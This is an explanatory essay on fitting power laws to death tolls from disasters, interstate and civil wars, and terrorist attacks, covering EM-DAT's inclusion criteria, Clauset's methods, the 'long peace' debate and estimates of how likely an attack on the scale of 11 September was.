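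The village's nine deaths have a magnitude of 0.95, just short of the 1.00 for ten deaths. An accident that kills ten people in a city of ten million qualifies, although it kills only one resident in a million and the village lost a far larger share of its population. EM-DAT's criteria take no account of population size, so the database tends to miss catastrophes in very small communities.

Changing the thresholds would not solve this, because any fixed threshold excludes some event just below it. The usual defence of fixed thresholds is that they let researchers compare one country or decade with another. Speybroeck, Noy and colleagues (2026), in *The emergency events database, EM-DAT, must be preserved*, stress the database's transparent criteria and the work of keeping its records comparable across decades. They see it as a shared framework for local studies, which can add the detail EM-DAT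 lacks.

This answers the complaint about ten and 100 fairly well, but it doesn't answer PreventionWeb's further complaint about the emergency criterion. Declaring an emergency or asking for foreign help is a political decision. Leaders may hold back for fear of looking incompetent, or act early to seem decisive. The legal power to make these decisions has changed a great deal since 1900, and aid from a colonial power to its colony might not have counted as international until the colony became independent. The safest way to get a consistent list is to keep only the records with at least ten deaths.

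### Epidemics and heatwaves

The criteria work best for sudden events in one place, such as a flood or a plane crash, and poorly for epidemics. A hundred cases of seasonal influenza are routine and a hundred cases of Ebola are an emergency, but both meet the threshold of 100 people affected. Delforge and colleagues concede that for epidemics the thresholds are often too low and impractical to monitor.

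*What makes an epidemic a disaster* (Tonnelier, Delforge and colleagues, 2025) surveyed experts about what should replace the existing entry thresholds for epidemics. The experts agreed that epidemics belong in a disaster database but had trouble naming a threshold. They suggested criteria that vary with the pathogen, and thought an outbreak becomes a disaster when it disrupts society, especially health care. They favoured deaths and confirmed cases as the main indicators. Separate thresholds for each pathogen would probably describe epidemics better, but the database would lose the single rule that makes an epidemic comparable with a flood.

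Few heatwave victims have heat listed on their death certificates, so researchers have to estimate the toll by comparing deaths during the heatwave with the number they would normally expect. This requires good death registration. As a result, about a third of the 275 heatwaves that EM-DAT recorded from 2000 to 2024 were in seven countries (Japan, India, Pakistan, the United States, Belgium, France and the United Kingdom), and sub-Saharan Africa is largely missing. A heatwave there may kill thousands of people without being recorded as passing the ten-death threshold, because nobody has estimated the toll.

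### EM-DAT since the end of US funding

EM-DAT lost most of its income in February 2025, when the Trump administration was dismantling USAID, the US foreign aid agency. Dunne reports in *EM-DAT* (2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that USAID had supplied 90% of the database's funding. The team needs only about €300,000 a year.

At the start of 2026 the database's director, Niko Speybroeck, set out a funding plan in *2025: A Turning Point for the EM-DAT Emergency Events Database*. The data would stay free for non-commercial users, while commercial subscriptions and a new premium service would raise money. In March, four climate scientists warned in an open letter, *The World's collective disaster memory must be preserved* (2026), that the database might have to close. More than 4,000 academics and students had signed the letter by late May, when Speybroeck told Dunne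 that he had received positive signals from possible funders but there was "nothing on paper yet".

EM-DAT is still operating. Its team issued a new licence agreement on 16 November 2026, according to the change log in its *Introduction*. But on the history page, the team still says the database's continuity depends on users and partners, and names no successor to USAID.

Even a partial funding cut could distort the data. The team pays for a subscription to the news agency Agence France-Presse, which Delforge and colleagues describe as important for tracking smaller, more frequent disasters. If the team had to cancel it, small events would probably be the first to disappear from the record, and disasters would seem to be becoming less frequent.

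## Fitting a power law to war deaths

Of the 315 wars on Richardson's list, two have magnitude 7, seven have magnitude 6, and the other 306 have magnitudes from 3 to 5. If each magnitude had about 3.2 times as many wars as the next one up, magnitudes 3 to 7 would have 218, 67, 21, 6 and 2 wars, which is close to those counts. A constant ratio like this gives a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and Richardson's wars lie roughly on such a line. According to *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, this pattern implies that a single formula covers both the common small wars and the rare catastrophic ones, with no statistical boundary between them.

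It makes more sense to treat the power law as a claim about wars alone. According to Clauset, Richardson thought it held for quarrels of every size, from homicides upwards, but his own figures don't support that. Extending the line three magnitudes down from 218 wars of magnitude 3 gives about 7,000 quarrels of magnitude 0, but there were at least three million. The line must therefore be much steeper between murders and small wars than among the wars.

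### The formula

A power law is a distribution in which the probability density of an event of size x is proportional to x^(−α). The density at x is the probability of a toll within a narrow range around x, divided by the width of that range. The exponent α (alpha) sets how fast frequency falls with size. If α is 2, for instance, doubling the toll cuts the density to a quarter. The formula can't hold all the way down, because x^(−α) grows without limit as x approaches zero, so it applies only above a tail cutoff, x_min. With the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the density is

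p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) × (x / x_min)^(−α)

The exceedance curve, which gives the share of events at least as large as x, is usually more convenient. It is the sum of the density from x to infinity. The integral of x^(−α) over that range is x^(1 − α) / (α − 1), provided α is greater than 1, and multiplying by the constants gives

P(x) = (x / x_min)^(−(α − 1))

With α at 1.5 and a cutoff of 1,000 deaths, the share of events that kill at least 100,000 people is 100^(−0.5), or one in ten.

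Taking base-ten logarithms turns the tolls into magnitudes. If m is the magnitude of x and m_min the magnitude of the cutoff, then

log₁₀ P = −(α − 1) × (m − m_min)

This is the equation of a straight line with a downward slope of α − 1. The density is also a straight line on logarithmic axes, but its downward slope is α, so readers have to know which curve a graph shows to get the exponent from it.

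Each increase of one magnitude divides P by 10^(α − 1), so events of at least magnitude 6 are rarer than events of at least magnitude 5 by that factor. The same ratio holds between neighbouring classes one magnitude wide. The factor is 3.2 when α is 1.5, 10 when α is 2, and 32 when α is 2.5.

### Which magnitudes hold the most deaths

Events one magnitude higher are ten times as deadly and 10^(α − 1) times rarer, so the total deaths at each magnitude are 10 / 10^(α − 1), or 10^(2 − α), times the total at the magnitude below. Each magnitude therefore adds more deaths than the one below it if α is less than 2, and fewer if α is greater than 2.

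The table starts from 1,000 events of magnitude 3 and counts every event at its class's central toll.

| Magnitude | Events and deaths, α = 1.5 | Events and deaths, α = 2 | Events and deaths, α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 events, 1 million deaths | 1,000 events, 1 million deaths | 1,000 events, 1 million deaths |
| 4 | 316 events, 3.2 million deaths | 100 events, 1 million deaths | 32 events, 320,000 deaths |
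| 5 | 100 events, 10 million deaths | 10 events, 1 million deaths | 1 event, 100,000 deaths |

With an exponent of 1.5, preventing all 1,000 of the smallest events would save a tenth as many lives as preventing the 100 largest. With an exponent of 2.5, preventing the smallest events would save ten times as many lives as preventing the largest.

In Richardson's catalogue, the number of events falls from three million quarrels of magnitude 0 to about 218 wars of magnitude 3. That is a factor of about 24 per magnitude, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.4. Among the wars, the number falls by a factor of 3.2 per magnitude, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.5. Each step up in magnitude means ten times as many deaths per event, so total deaths per class fall from the murders to the small wars and then rise towards the world wars. The murders and the world wars therefore account for most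 of the deaths.

### Estimating the exponent

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out what has become the standard way to fit a power law and test it. They estimate α by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. If the events are independent, the probability of the whole list is the product of the densities of the individual tolls. The logarithm of that product is a sum:

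ln L = n ln(α − 1) − n ln x_min − α Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

Here n is the number of events at or above the cutoff, x_i is the toll of each one, and Σ means adding up over all of them. As α rises, the first term increases and the last one becomes more negative. The total peaks where its derivative is zero, which is where n / (α − 1) equals Σ ln(x_i / x_min). Solving for α gives

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

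Six invented wars with a cutoff of 1,000 deaths show how the formula works.

| Deaths | Deaths divided by x_min | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.693 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 1.386 |
| 6,000 | 6 | 1.792 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 2.996 |
| 200,000 | 200 | 5.298 |
| Sum | | 12.571 |

The estimated exponent α is 1 + 6 / 12.571, or 1.48. Its standard error is roughly (α − 1) / √n, or 0.19 here, so the estimate is imprecise with only six wars. Clauset and colleagues suggest having at least 50 events.

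The same calculation is shorter in magnitudes. α is 1 + 0.434 / d, where d is the events' average distance above the cutoff in magnitudes. The six wars are on average 0.91 magnitudes above the cutoff of 1,000 deaths, so α is 1 + 0.434 / 0.91, or about 1.48.

Because the formula uses logarithms, the kind of error that Richardson worried about has little effect on the estimated exponent. If the largest war killed 400,000 people instead of 200,000, the estimate falls only from 1.48 to 1.45. Multiplying every toll and the cutoff by four doesn't change it at all, so leaving out indirect deaths wouldn't affect the estimate if they were always the same multiple of direct deaths. But that multiple varies between wars, and if it tends to be higher for large wars, or for small ones, leaving out indirect deaths would shift the estimate.

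### Choosing the cutoff and testing the fit

The formula requires a value for x_min. If the cutoff is too low, the sample includes events that don't follow the power law, which biases the estimate of the exponent. If it is too high, the analyst discards usable data. In the invented example, raising the cutoff to 2,000 removes one war and changes the estimate from 1.48 to 1.57.

Clauset and colleagues fit α to the events above each possible cutoff and keep the cutoff with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. This distance is the widest vertical gap between the exceedance curve of the data and that of the fitted power law. All six invented wars killed at least 1,500 people, but the power law fitted above 1,000 deaths predicts that only 82% of wars would. That gap of 18 percentage points is the widest, so the distance is 0.18.

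This always produces a best-fitting power law, even for data that look nothing like one, so the fit needs a separate test. A computer generates many artificial datasets that follow the fitted power law above the cutoff and resemble the real data below it. It then fits a new power law to each one, with its own cutoff and exponent, and measures the distance again. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that fit worse than the real one. A high p-value therefore supports the power law, whereas in many other tests a low one supports the researcher's hypothesis. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less, and recommend about 2,500 artificial datasets for a p-value accurate to two decimal places.

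The last step is to compare the power law with other long-tailed distributions. The most important is the lognormal, in which the magnitudes follow a bell curve. The analyst calculates the probability of the data under each distribution, divides one by the other, and takes the logarithm. The sign of the result shows which distribution fits better, and a further test shows whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce.

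### Why a straight line on a graph misleads

Many researchers have instead drawn a line through the points, either by eye or by least squares, the usual method for fitting a straight line. Clauset and colleagues compared least squares with maximum likelihood on 10,000 artificial values drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Maximum likelihood gave an estimate of 2.50. Least squares gave 1.39 on a histogram with equal intervals, with a stated error of only 0.05, and 1.19 on one with logarithmic intervals.

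An error of this size moves the exponent from above 2 to below it. In the artificial data, events of each magnitude were 32 times rarer than those one magnitude lower and added fewer deaths in total. With an exponent of 1.39, they would be only 2.5 times rarer and would add more deaths. Goldstein, Morris and Yen also found, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, that graphical fits were biased and that maximum likelihood was far more robust.

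Much of the trouble comes from the largest events, which are few. An interval with one event gets as much weight as an interval with thousands, and an empty interval drops out of the calculation because zero has no logarithm. Moving a single war to another class can also change the slope at the top of the graph. If one of Richardson's two wars of magnitude 7 had fallen just short of that class, the counts for magnitudes 6 and 7 would have been eight and one instead of seven and two, and the exponent calculated from them would be 1.90 instead of 1.54.

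Fitting a line to the exceedance curve works better. In the same test it gave 2.48 or 2.49, although for whole-number data it gave 2.37 and 2.57. The usual error formula is still wrong, because each point on the curve includes all the events included in the points to its right, so the points aren't independent. An exceedance curve must also equal 1 at the cutoff, and a regression line may not.

A line that looks straight on logarithmic axes isn't evidence of a power law. Clauset and colleagues plotted three samples of 100 values, one each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight.

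### The exponent for wars between states

Clauset applied the full method to the 95 interstate wars that the Correlates of War project lists for 1823 to 2003. The best cutoff was 7,061 deaths, or magnitude 3.85, which left 51 wars in the tail. The exponent was 1.53 ± 0.07, and the p-value was 0.78, far above the 0.1 threshold for rejecting a power law.

With this exponent, wars become about 3.4 times rarer with each magnitude, and each magnitude adds about three times as many deaths as the one below. If the exponent is off by its standard error, the first figure could be as low as 2.9 or as high as 4.0. Either way it is clearly below 2, so most battle deaths come from the few largest wars. (Terrorist attacks have an exponent above 2.)

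The fitted curve matches the record well. It predicts that about 25 of the 51 wars would have at least 26,625 battle deaths, and 24 did. It also predicts 0.8 wars as large as the Second World War, and there was one. The Second World War is therefore about as large as one would expect the largest of 51 wars with this exponent to be. This isn't an independent check of the curve, since Clauset used the same wars to fit it.

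Clauset also tested Richardson's claim about timing. A new interstate war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between outbreaks are consistent with a constant yearly probability, although with a p-value of 0.13 this claim came much closer to rejection than the one about sizes. Together, the two results give a model in which wars break out at random at a constant rate and their sizes come from an unchanging distribution. Under this model, Clauset calculates a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years.

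### What a passed test does not prove

A p-value of 0.78 means that the data are compatible with a power law, but not that a power law produced them. When Clauset and colleagues ran the test on artificial data, samples of 100 or fewer from lognormal and exponential distributions usually passed too, and Clauset's tail has only 51 wars. In another experiment, with data designed to make the cutoff hard to find, the method needed about 1,000 events above the cutoff to locate it well.

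Clauset and colleagues also tested an older list of 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, measuring each by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries at war. A power law with an exponent of 1.7 was consistent with the data (p = 0.20). It fitted significantly better than an exponential distribution. A lognormal fitted slightly better than the power law, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They rated the support for a power law as "moderate". Of their 24 datasets, which ranged from solar flares to surnames, 17 were consistent with a power law, but they ruled out the alternatives for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*.

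The power law and lognormal curves nearly coincide over the range of the data, so for many purposes the choice between them hardly matters. But they can diverge enormously beyond that range, so the choice is crucial for estimating the chance of a war larger than any on record.

The power law also describes only the larger wars on the list. The other 44 interstate wars, with between 1,000 and 7,061 battle deaths, follow a slightly more curved line. Clauset suggests that different processes may produce small and large wars. Small wars may also be missing from the record, as small disasters are from EM-DAT, though he considers the data comprehensive for this period.

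### Have large wars become rarer?

No war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War in battle deaths. The historian John Gaddis named this period the "long peace" in 1986, referring mainly to the United States and the Soviet Union, which had avoided fighting each other directly despite many provocations. Pinker made it part of his case for a long decline in violence. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) lists the causes usually given by scholars who see a decline in war: the spread of democracy, peacetime alliances, trade and international organisations.

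Pinker discussed Richardson's power law. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, quotes him as writing that a war with 100 million deaths is extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". His critics also start from the power law, and argue that if a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, a long run of smaller ones may just be luck.

Clauset tested this by simulation. He called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of the 95 wars. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then kept the start dates of all 95 wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes, so the simulated wars had no trend in size. In 62% of these simulated histories, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars.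 In 11%, there was a period as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars broke out.

He also estimated how long the peace would have to last before chance became an implausible explanation. If large wars continue at one every 12.8 years, it would have to last about another century after 2003. In the 2018 article he put the time needed at 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars at all, the time needed would be only a few decades shorter.

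The 62% figure may make the long peace look more ordinary than it is, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. Correlates of War lists 38 interstate wars since 1946, and five of them were large, compared with 19 of the 57 before. If each of the 38 had a one-in-four chance of being large, the probability of five or fewer large ones would be about 6%. But this calculation is biased towards finding a decline, because people chose 1945 as the dividing line after seeing what came before it. A fair figure is probably somewhere between 6% and 62%, so the record is only weak evidence of a decline.

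The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a conclusion similar to Clauset's in a 2019 book. As Spagat and colleagues describe it, he fitted separate power laws to wars before and after the end of the Second World War and could not reject the hypothesis that the two had the same slope. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a textbook chapter, summarises his warning about method: ordinary statistical tests assume that averages settle down as data accumulate, and with a power law like this one they may not. (For an exponent below 2, the theoretical mean is infinite.)

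Other researchers have looked for a change point, the date when the wars before it differ most clearly from the wars after it. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the sizes of all interstate wars instead of only the largest and found 1950 to be the most likely date for a change towards smaller wars. An earlier analysis by the same team had pointed to 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess but the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

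A 30-year range is wide for a turning point. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) criticised Hjort's early work for allowing only one change and assuming a particular form of distribution. The published version, *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and MacKay, 2020), used a more flexible method. According to Spagat and colleagues, it too found a change at 1950, but also one at 1910 and possibly others in the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s. This is evidence against a constant process over two centuries, but not necessarily for a lasting move towards peace, because a process that has changed several times could change again.

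Part of the disagreement comes from the data. Spagat and colleagues object that the Correlates of War list leaves out 19th-century wars unless Britain or France recognised the belligerents as states, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. It also begins just after the Napoleonic Wars. Both gaps make the 19th century look more peaceful than it was, which hides any later decline. They instead used Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. In it, new wars became much less frequent after 1950, and the evidence for a decline remained strong when they counted only the larger wars. The dataset includes only wars in which organised armies fought direct battles, so the result doesn't show that insurgencies or massacres have declined.

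Improvements in medicine complicate comparisons of battle deaths over time. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that soldiers now survive wounds that would once have killed them, so a fall in deaths may overstate the fall in fighting. Spagat and colleagues accept that the effect is real, at least for rich countries, but count it as one of the reasons for the decline rather than an objection to it. They are right if the scale measures only deaths. On such a scale, a war has a lower magnitude if doctors save half the wounded who would otherwise have died, even if the fighting is just as fierce.

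The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Clauset argues that any fall in the risk of a large war after 1945 can't have been dramatic, which leaves room for a smaller one. Even this claim may be too strong for the very largest wars. Suppose the exponent rose from 1.53 to 1.7 after the Second World War. The share of wars in the tail with at least ten million battle deaths would then fall by more than two-thirds. But a sample of 25 wars gives a standard error of about 0.14 at that exponent, so researchers could easily miss the change, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none occurred.

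The number of conflicts has been rising. The Uppsala programme recorded 65 conflicts involving a state in 2025, eight of them between states. According to *美媒：五大因素令冲突再次席卷全球* (2026), the Chinese newspaper 参考消息's digest of a Newsweek article, the world has not seen so many at once since the Second World War. Uppsala's threshold for counting a conflict is low, so the rise is weak evidence about the risk of a very large war.

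Clauset's model fits the data with constant rules, even though the world's population, the number of states and the technology of war have all changed enormously since 1823. Clauset calls this "a profound mystery" and suggests that regional changes may have cancelled each other out, with wars becoming rarer in Europe and more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

### How wars become large

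A power law describes how often wars reach each size but doesn't explain how they get there. A war can become large by starting with intense fighting, by lasting a long time or by escalating. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, which Clauset wrote with Barbara Walter, Lars-Erik Cederman and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, concludes that wars become large mainly by escalating. The paper circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in Science Advances in August 2026.

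The researchers used PRIO's yearly figures for battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. For each year of a war, they divided the next year's deaths by that year's to get an escalation factor. A rise from 1,000 deaths one year to 10,000 the next gives a factor of 10, and a fall from 10,000 to 1,000 gives a factor of 0.1. In Guatemala's civil war, for example, battle deaths stayed at around 2,000 a year for most of three decades but jumped to 10,000 a year in the early 1980s.

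The most common factor was 1, meaning no change, which made up 44% of the factors for civil wars. That share is probably too high, because when PRIO had only a total for several years, it often divided the deaths evenly among them. Large increases were about as common as equally large decreases. In any further year of fighting, a war had about a 10% chance of doubling in intensity and about a 1% chance of growing at least tenfold.

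To find out whether these changes could account for the sizes of whole wars, the researchers simulated civil wars. For each one, they drew a duration and a first-year death toll from the historical record, multiplied the toll by a randomly drawn escalation factor for each further year, and added up the deaths. The simulated sizes closely matched the real distribution. When the researchers removed escalation, keeping each war at its initial intensity, the simulation produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths. Duration alone accounts for only 15% of the variation in size among wars.

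Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they exceed about 500 battle deaths a year, while interstate wars remain as likely to escalate as to de-escalate, however large they become. The researchers suggest that a civil war may be limited by the population of a single country and the resources of its rebels. States can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and draw in allies, as they did in 1914.

This would explain why civil wars last longer but kill fewer people. Since 1946, the average interstate war has lasted 2.1 years and caused about 93,000 battle deaths, while the average civil war has lasted 3.5 years and caused about 21,000. It also means that the power law for interstate wars predicts too many very large civil wars. China's civil war, with more than a million battle deaths from 1946 onwards, is an exception. The researchers note that rebels who build something like a state, as the Chinese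 communists did, may escape the usual limits.

The evidence is much better for civil wars than for interstate wars. PRIO's data yielded 1,415 escalation factors for civil wars but only 97 for interstate wars, from 18 conflicts, so the researchers borrowed the civil-war factors, removed their tendency to de-escalate, and multiplied the first-year tolls by 20. The results came fairly close to the real sizes of interstate wars but included too few of the very largest. Applying two escalation factors per year instead of one gave a close match. The researchers tried several versions and others also worked, so this shows that escalation could produce the power law, but not that it did. In its published abstract, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* calls escalation "a plausible mechanism" for the pattern.

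If the model is right, nobody can forecast the size of a war with much confidence when it begins. The researchers used the model to simulate hypothetical civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria. The most common outcomes were around 50,000 battle deaths in China and India and around 10,000 in the United States and Nigeria. But for each country, most of the simulated wars caused between 1,000 and a million deaths, a range of three magnitudes.

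## Terrorist attacks and the odds of the largest ones

Terrorist attacks become rarer with size much faster than wars do. According to *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016), wars and natural disasters have similar exponents, between 1.5 and 1.8, while terrorist attacks have an exponent of about 2.4. Because that is above 2, the largest attacks don't dominate the total number of deaths the way the largest wars do. That exponent still leaves a fair chance of an attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001.

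### The exponent for single attacks

In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) studied how the frequency of terrorist attacks varies with the number of deaths, as Richardson had done for wars. They used a database from the US National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, which listed more than 28,000 attacks from 1968 to June 2006, 9,101 of them deadly. They fitted a power law to the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people, the best cutoff for the tail, and found an exponent of 2.38 ± 0.06.

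With this exponent, attacks become about 24 times rarer with each step up in magnitude (25 times if the exponent is rounded to 2.4), and each magnitude adds only about 40% as many deaths as the one below. Wars between states become only 3.4 times rarer. The 9,101 attacks killed about 40,000 people, 7% of them (2,749) in the attack on New York on 11 September, whereas the two world wars account for about 60% of the deaths in Richardson's catalogue.

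The exponent varies with the weapon. For this comparison, the researchers counted the injured as well as the dead.

| Weapon | Attacks | Tail cutoff (casualties) | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 1 | 1.5 ± 0.2 |
| Fire | 133 | 2 | 1.9 ± 0.1 |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 5 | 2.17 ± 0.09 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 5 | 2.37 ± 0.05 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 49 | 2.52 ± 0.07 |
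| Knives | 254 | 3 | 2.6 ± 0.2 |

The alarming figure for chemical and biological weapons is unreliable. It comes from 19 attacks, and the researchers think the casualty count for the largest, the sarin attack in Tokyo, is far too high.

The exponent for casualties was also lower in the 30 mostly rich countries of the OECD, at 2.02, than in the rest of the world, at 2.51. Attacks with ten times as many casualties were therefore about ten times rarer in OECD countries and 32 times rarer elsewhere. Clauset and colleagues doubt that wealth alone explains the difference, because eight countries, led by Turkey and France, had 84% of the OECD attacks. The power law holds within types of weapon and levels of wealth, but not within regions or tactics, according to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009).

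Which attacks the compilers included matters at least as much. Until 1998 the database covered mainly international attacks, in which attacker and target came from different countries, and the exponent for those years is about 1.9. It rose to around 2.5 once the compilers began adding large numbers of domestic attacks. So for international terrorism alone, larger attacks may account for slightly more of the deaths than smaller ones.

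Clauset and colleagues also proposed a simple mechanism that could produce a power law. Suppose the number of people an attack could kill doubles with each month of planning, but each month gives the police another chance to stop it. If half of the remaining plots fail each month, attacks twice as deadly are half as common, and the exponent is 2. If 62% fail, the exponent is 2.4. The researchers argue that states and terrorists are roughly evenly matched, with states slightly ahead, which would put the exponent a little above 2. They call this a toy model, and it omits nearly all the details of real attacks.

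### How unusual was 11 September?

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely it was that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill 2,749 people or more, the toll of the September 11 attack in New York. They first removed that attack from the data so that it couldn't influence the answer. The largest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500 people. A later version of the database they used listed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007.

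A rough estimate starts with the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. Under a power law with a cutoff of 10 and an exponent of 2.4, the share of these attacks that kill at least 2,749 people is (2,749 / 10)^(−1.4), or about one in 2,600. The probability that none of the 994 kills that many is 68%, which leaves a 32% chance that at least one does.

This treats the exponent and the cutoff as known. To allow for the uncertainty in both, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap, which works by resampling the data:

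1. Draw 13,274 attacks at random from the list, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit a tail to this new list.
3. Calculate the chance that at least one attack in the tail kills 2,749 people or more.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and average the results.

They also tried the lognormal and the stretched exponential, two distributions whose tails eventually fall faster than any power law. The 2007 study had rejected the lognormal, but in later tests neither distribution fitted significantly better or worse than the power law.

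| Tail | Probability, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, cutoff estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, cutoff fixed at 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential, cutoff fixed at 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal, cutoff fixed at 10 | 11% | 6–17% |

The first interval is so wide partly because 15% of the resampled lists gave a cutoff of 4 or 5 deaths and an exponent of about 2.2, which makes enormous attacks more likely.

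Clauset and Woodard had defined a statistically unlikely event as one with a probability below 1%. All four estimates are well above that, so they concluded that the attack's size was not an outlier. This is a modest claim, since an event with an 11% chance in 40 years is still fairly unlikely.

Some of their other checks gave results outside 11–35%. The Global Terrorism Database, a larger list from the University of Maryland, gave 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. The power law failed the goodness-of-fit test on those data, which Clauset and Woodard blamed on the many tolls recorded as round numbers such as 100 or 200. Fitting each type of weapon separately gave 56%. Attacks in OECD countries alone gave 3% or 23%, depending on how they chose the cutoff.

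### Too few large attacks

The journal published the paper with a rejoinder and six replies from other statisticians, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013). In the most damaging reply, Reich and Porter used a generalised Pareto distribution, a power law with an extra parameter that allows the tail to bend or even stop at a maximum size. With a cutoff of 10 deaths, it gave a 9% chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September. The chance fell to 1% with a cutoff of 50 and to almost zero with a cutoff of 100.

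They compared the problem to forecasting extreme rain in the southern United States, where thunderstorms produce most of the rain but tropical storms produce most of the extremes. Data on thunderstorms are of little use for predicting tropical storms. "Are there really 853 events that are comparable to 9/11?" they asked, referring to the attacks with more than ten deaths.

Mohler found a similar problem with bombings, where the power law fitted well overall but missed the 40 to 50 deadliest. When he fitted a separate line from 80 deaths upwards, the chance of a bombing as deadly as the New York attack dropped from 37% to about 4%. He attributed the poor fit to the method's choice of cutoff, which minimises the largest gap between the observed and fitted exceedance curves. Both curves are close to zero for the deadliest attacks, so even a bad fit there produces only a tiny gap. Schoenberg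 suggested trying the tapered Pareto distribution, which earthquake researchers use. It falls off faster at the highest death tolls, so it might make 11 September an outlier after all.

In their rejoinder, Clauset and Woodard said that flexible distributions tend to overfit, especially when a higher cutoff shrinks the sample. They preferred the power law because it was the only candidate with published mechanisms for large attacks. But they conceded that statistics has no clear rule for comparing models fitted above different cutoffs.

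The point about overfitting is sound. Reich and Porter's near-zero estimate rests on 33 attacks, each with about 500 deaths or fewer, which is too little data to establish that an attack killing 2,749 people is practically impossible. The argument from mechanisms is weaker, because nobody has shown that any of the proposed mechanisms is correct. Reich and Porter noted that the ordinary power law's estimates vary much less as the cutoff changes, though that doesn't make them correct.

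The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang tested the bootstrap on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. In two of their six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained it only 64% and 71% of the time. A fair range for the historical probability probably extends from about 1% to above 50%, so the attack still isn't a clear outlier.

### The forecasts for 2012–2021

For the forecasts, Clauset and Woodard put the New York attack back into the data and considered three possible future rates of terrorism. The rate was hard to guess because deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely due to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The table shows the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths during the decade.

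| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (optimistic) | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 (status quo) | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 (pessimistic) | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The number of attacks matters more here than the choice of distribution. It is also the part of the estimate that dependence between attacks distorts most, because one attack can provoke others and a single war can produce thousands. Picoli, del Castillo-Mussot and colleagues (2014), in *Universal bursty behaviour in human violent conflicts*, found that violence in Iraq, Afghanistan and Northern Ireland came in bursts. *Common statistical patterns in urban terrorism* reports that the timing of attacks on cities looked random and memoryless instead. Mohler modelled the clustering directly and expected 1,000 to 3,000 attacks with at least ten deaths in the decade. He therefore thought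 the status quo scenario the most likely of the three, since it implies about 1,650 such attacks, while the other two imply about 330 and 8,300.

Gill objected that the process generating attacks had changed. Home-grown terrorism had declined in Western Europe after groups such as the Provisional IRA and Baader-Meinhof disappeared, while Chechen terrorism had emerged after the Soviet collapse. Clauset and Woodard replied that their method doesn't require attacks to be independent, and that a better model of the links between them could be added. That is true, but nobody had such a model for the whole world. If attacks cluster in time without becoming deadlier, the fitted exponent can still hold, but a forecast for any one decade becomes less certain.

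No attack between 2012 and 2021 killed 2,749 or more people. The deadliest was probably Islamic State's massacre of captured cadets near Tikrit, Iraq, in June 2014, which may have killed as many as 1,700. Under the status quo scenario, the chance of a decade without an attack on the scale of 11 September was between 54% and 81%, so the outcome was unsurprising.

But terrorism rose steeply in the mid-2010s, when Islamic State and Boko Haram were at their strongest, so a higher attack rate may be a fairer comparison. If there were 5,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of seeing none that large would be about 21% under the power law and 59% under the lognormal, so the absence of one would favour the lognormal by almost three to one. This is mild evidence for a thinner tail, and a single attack that large would have reversed it.

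### Was 7 October one attack?

The Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 came after the forecast period. It killed about 1,200 people, which gives it a magnitude of 3.08 if it is counted as a single event, compared with 3.44 for the New York attack. The size of the Hamas-led attack was consistent with the fitted power law, under which about one in 800 attacks with at least ten deaths would be at least that deadly, or about two per decade in the status quo scenario.

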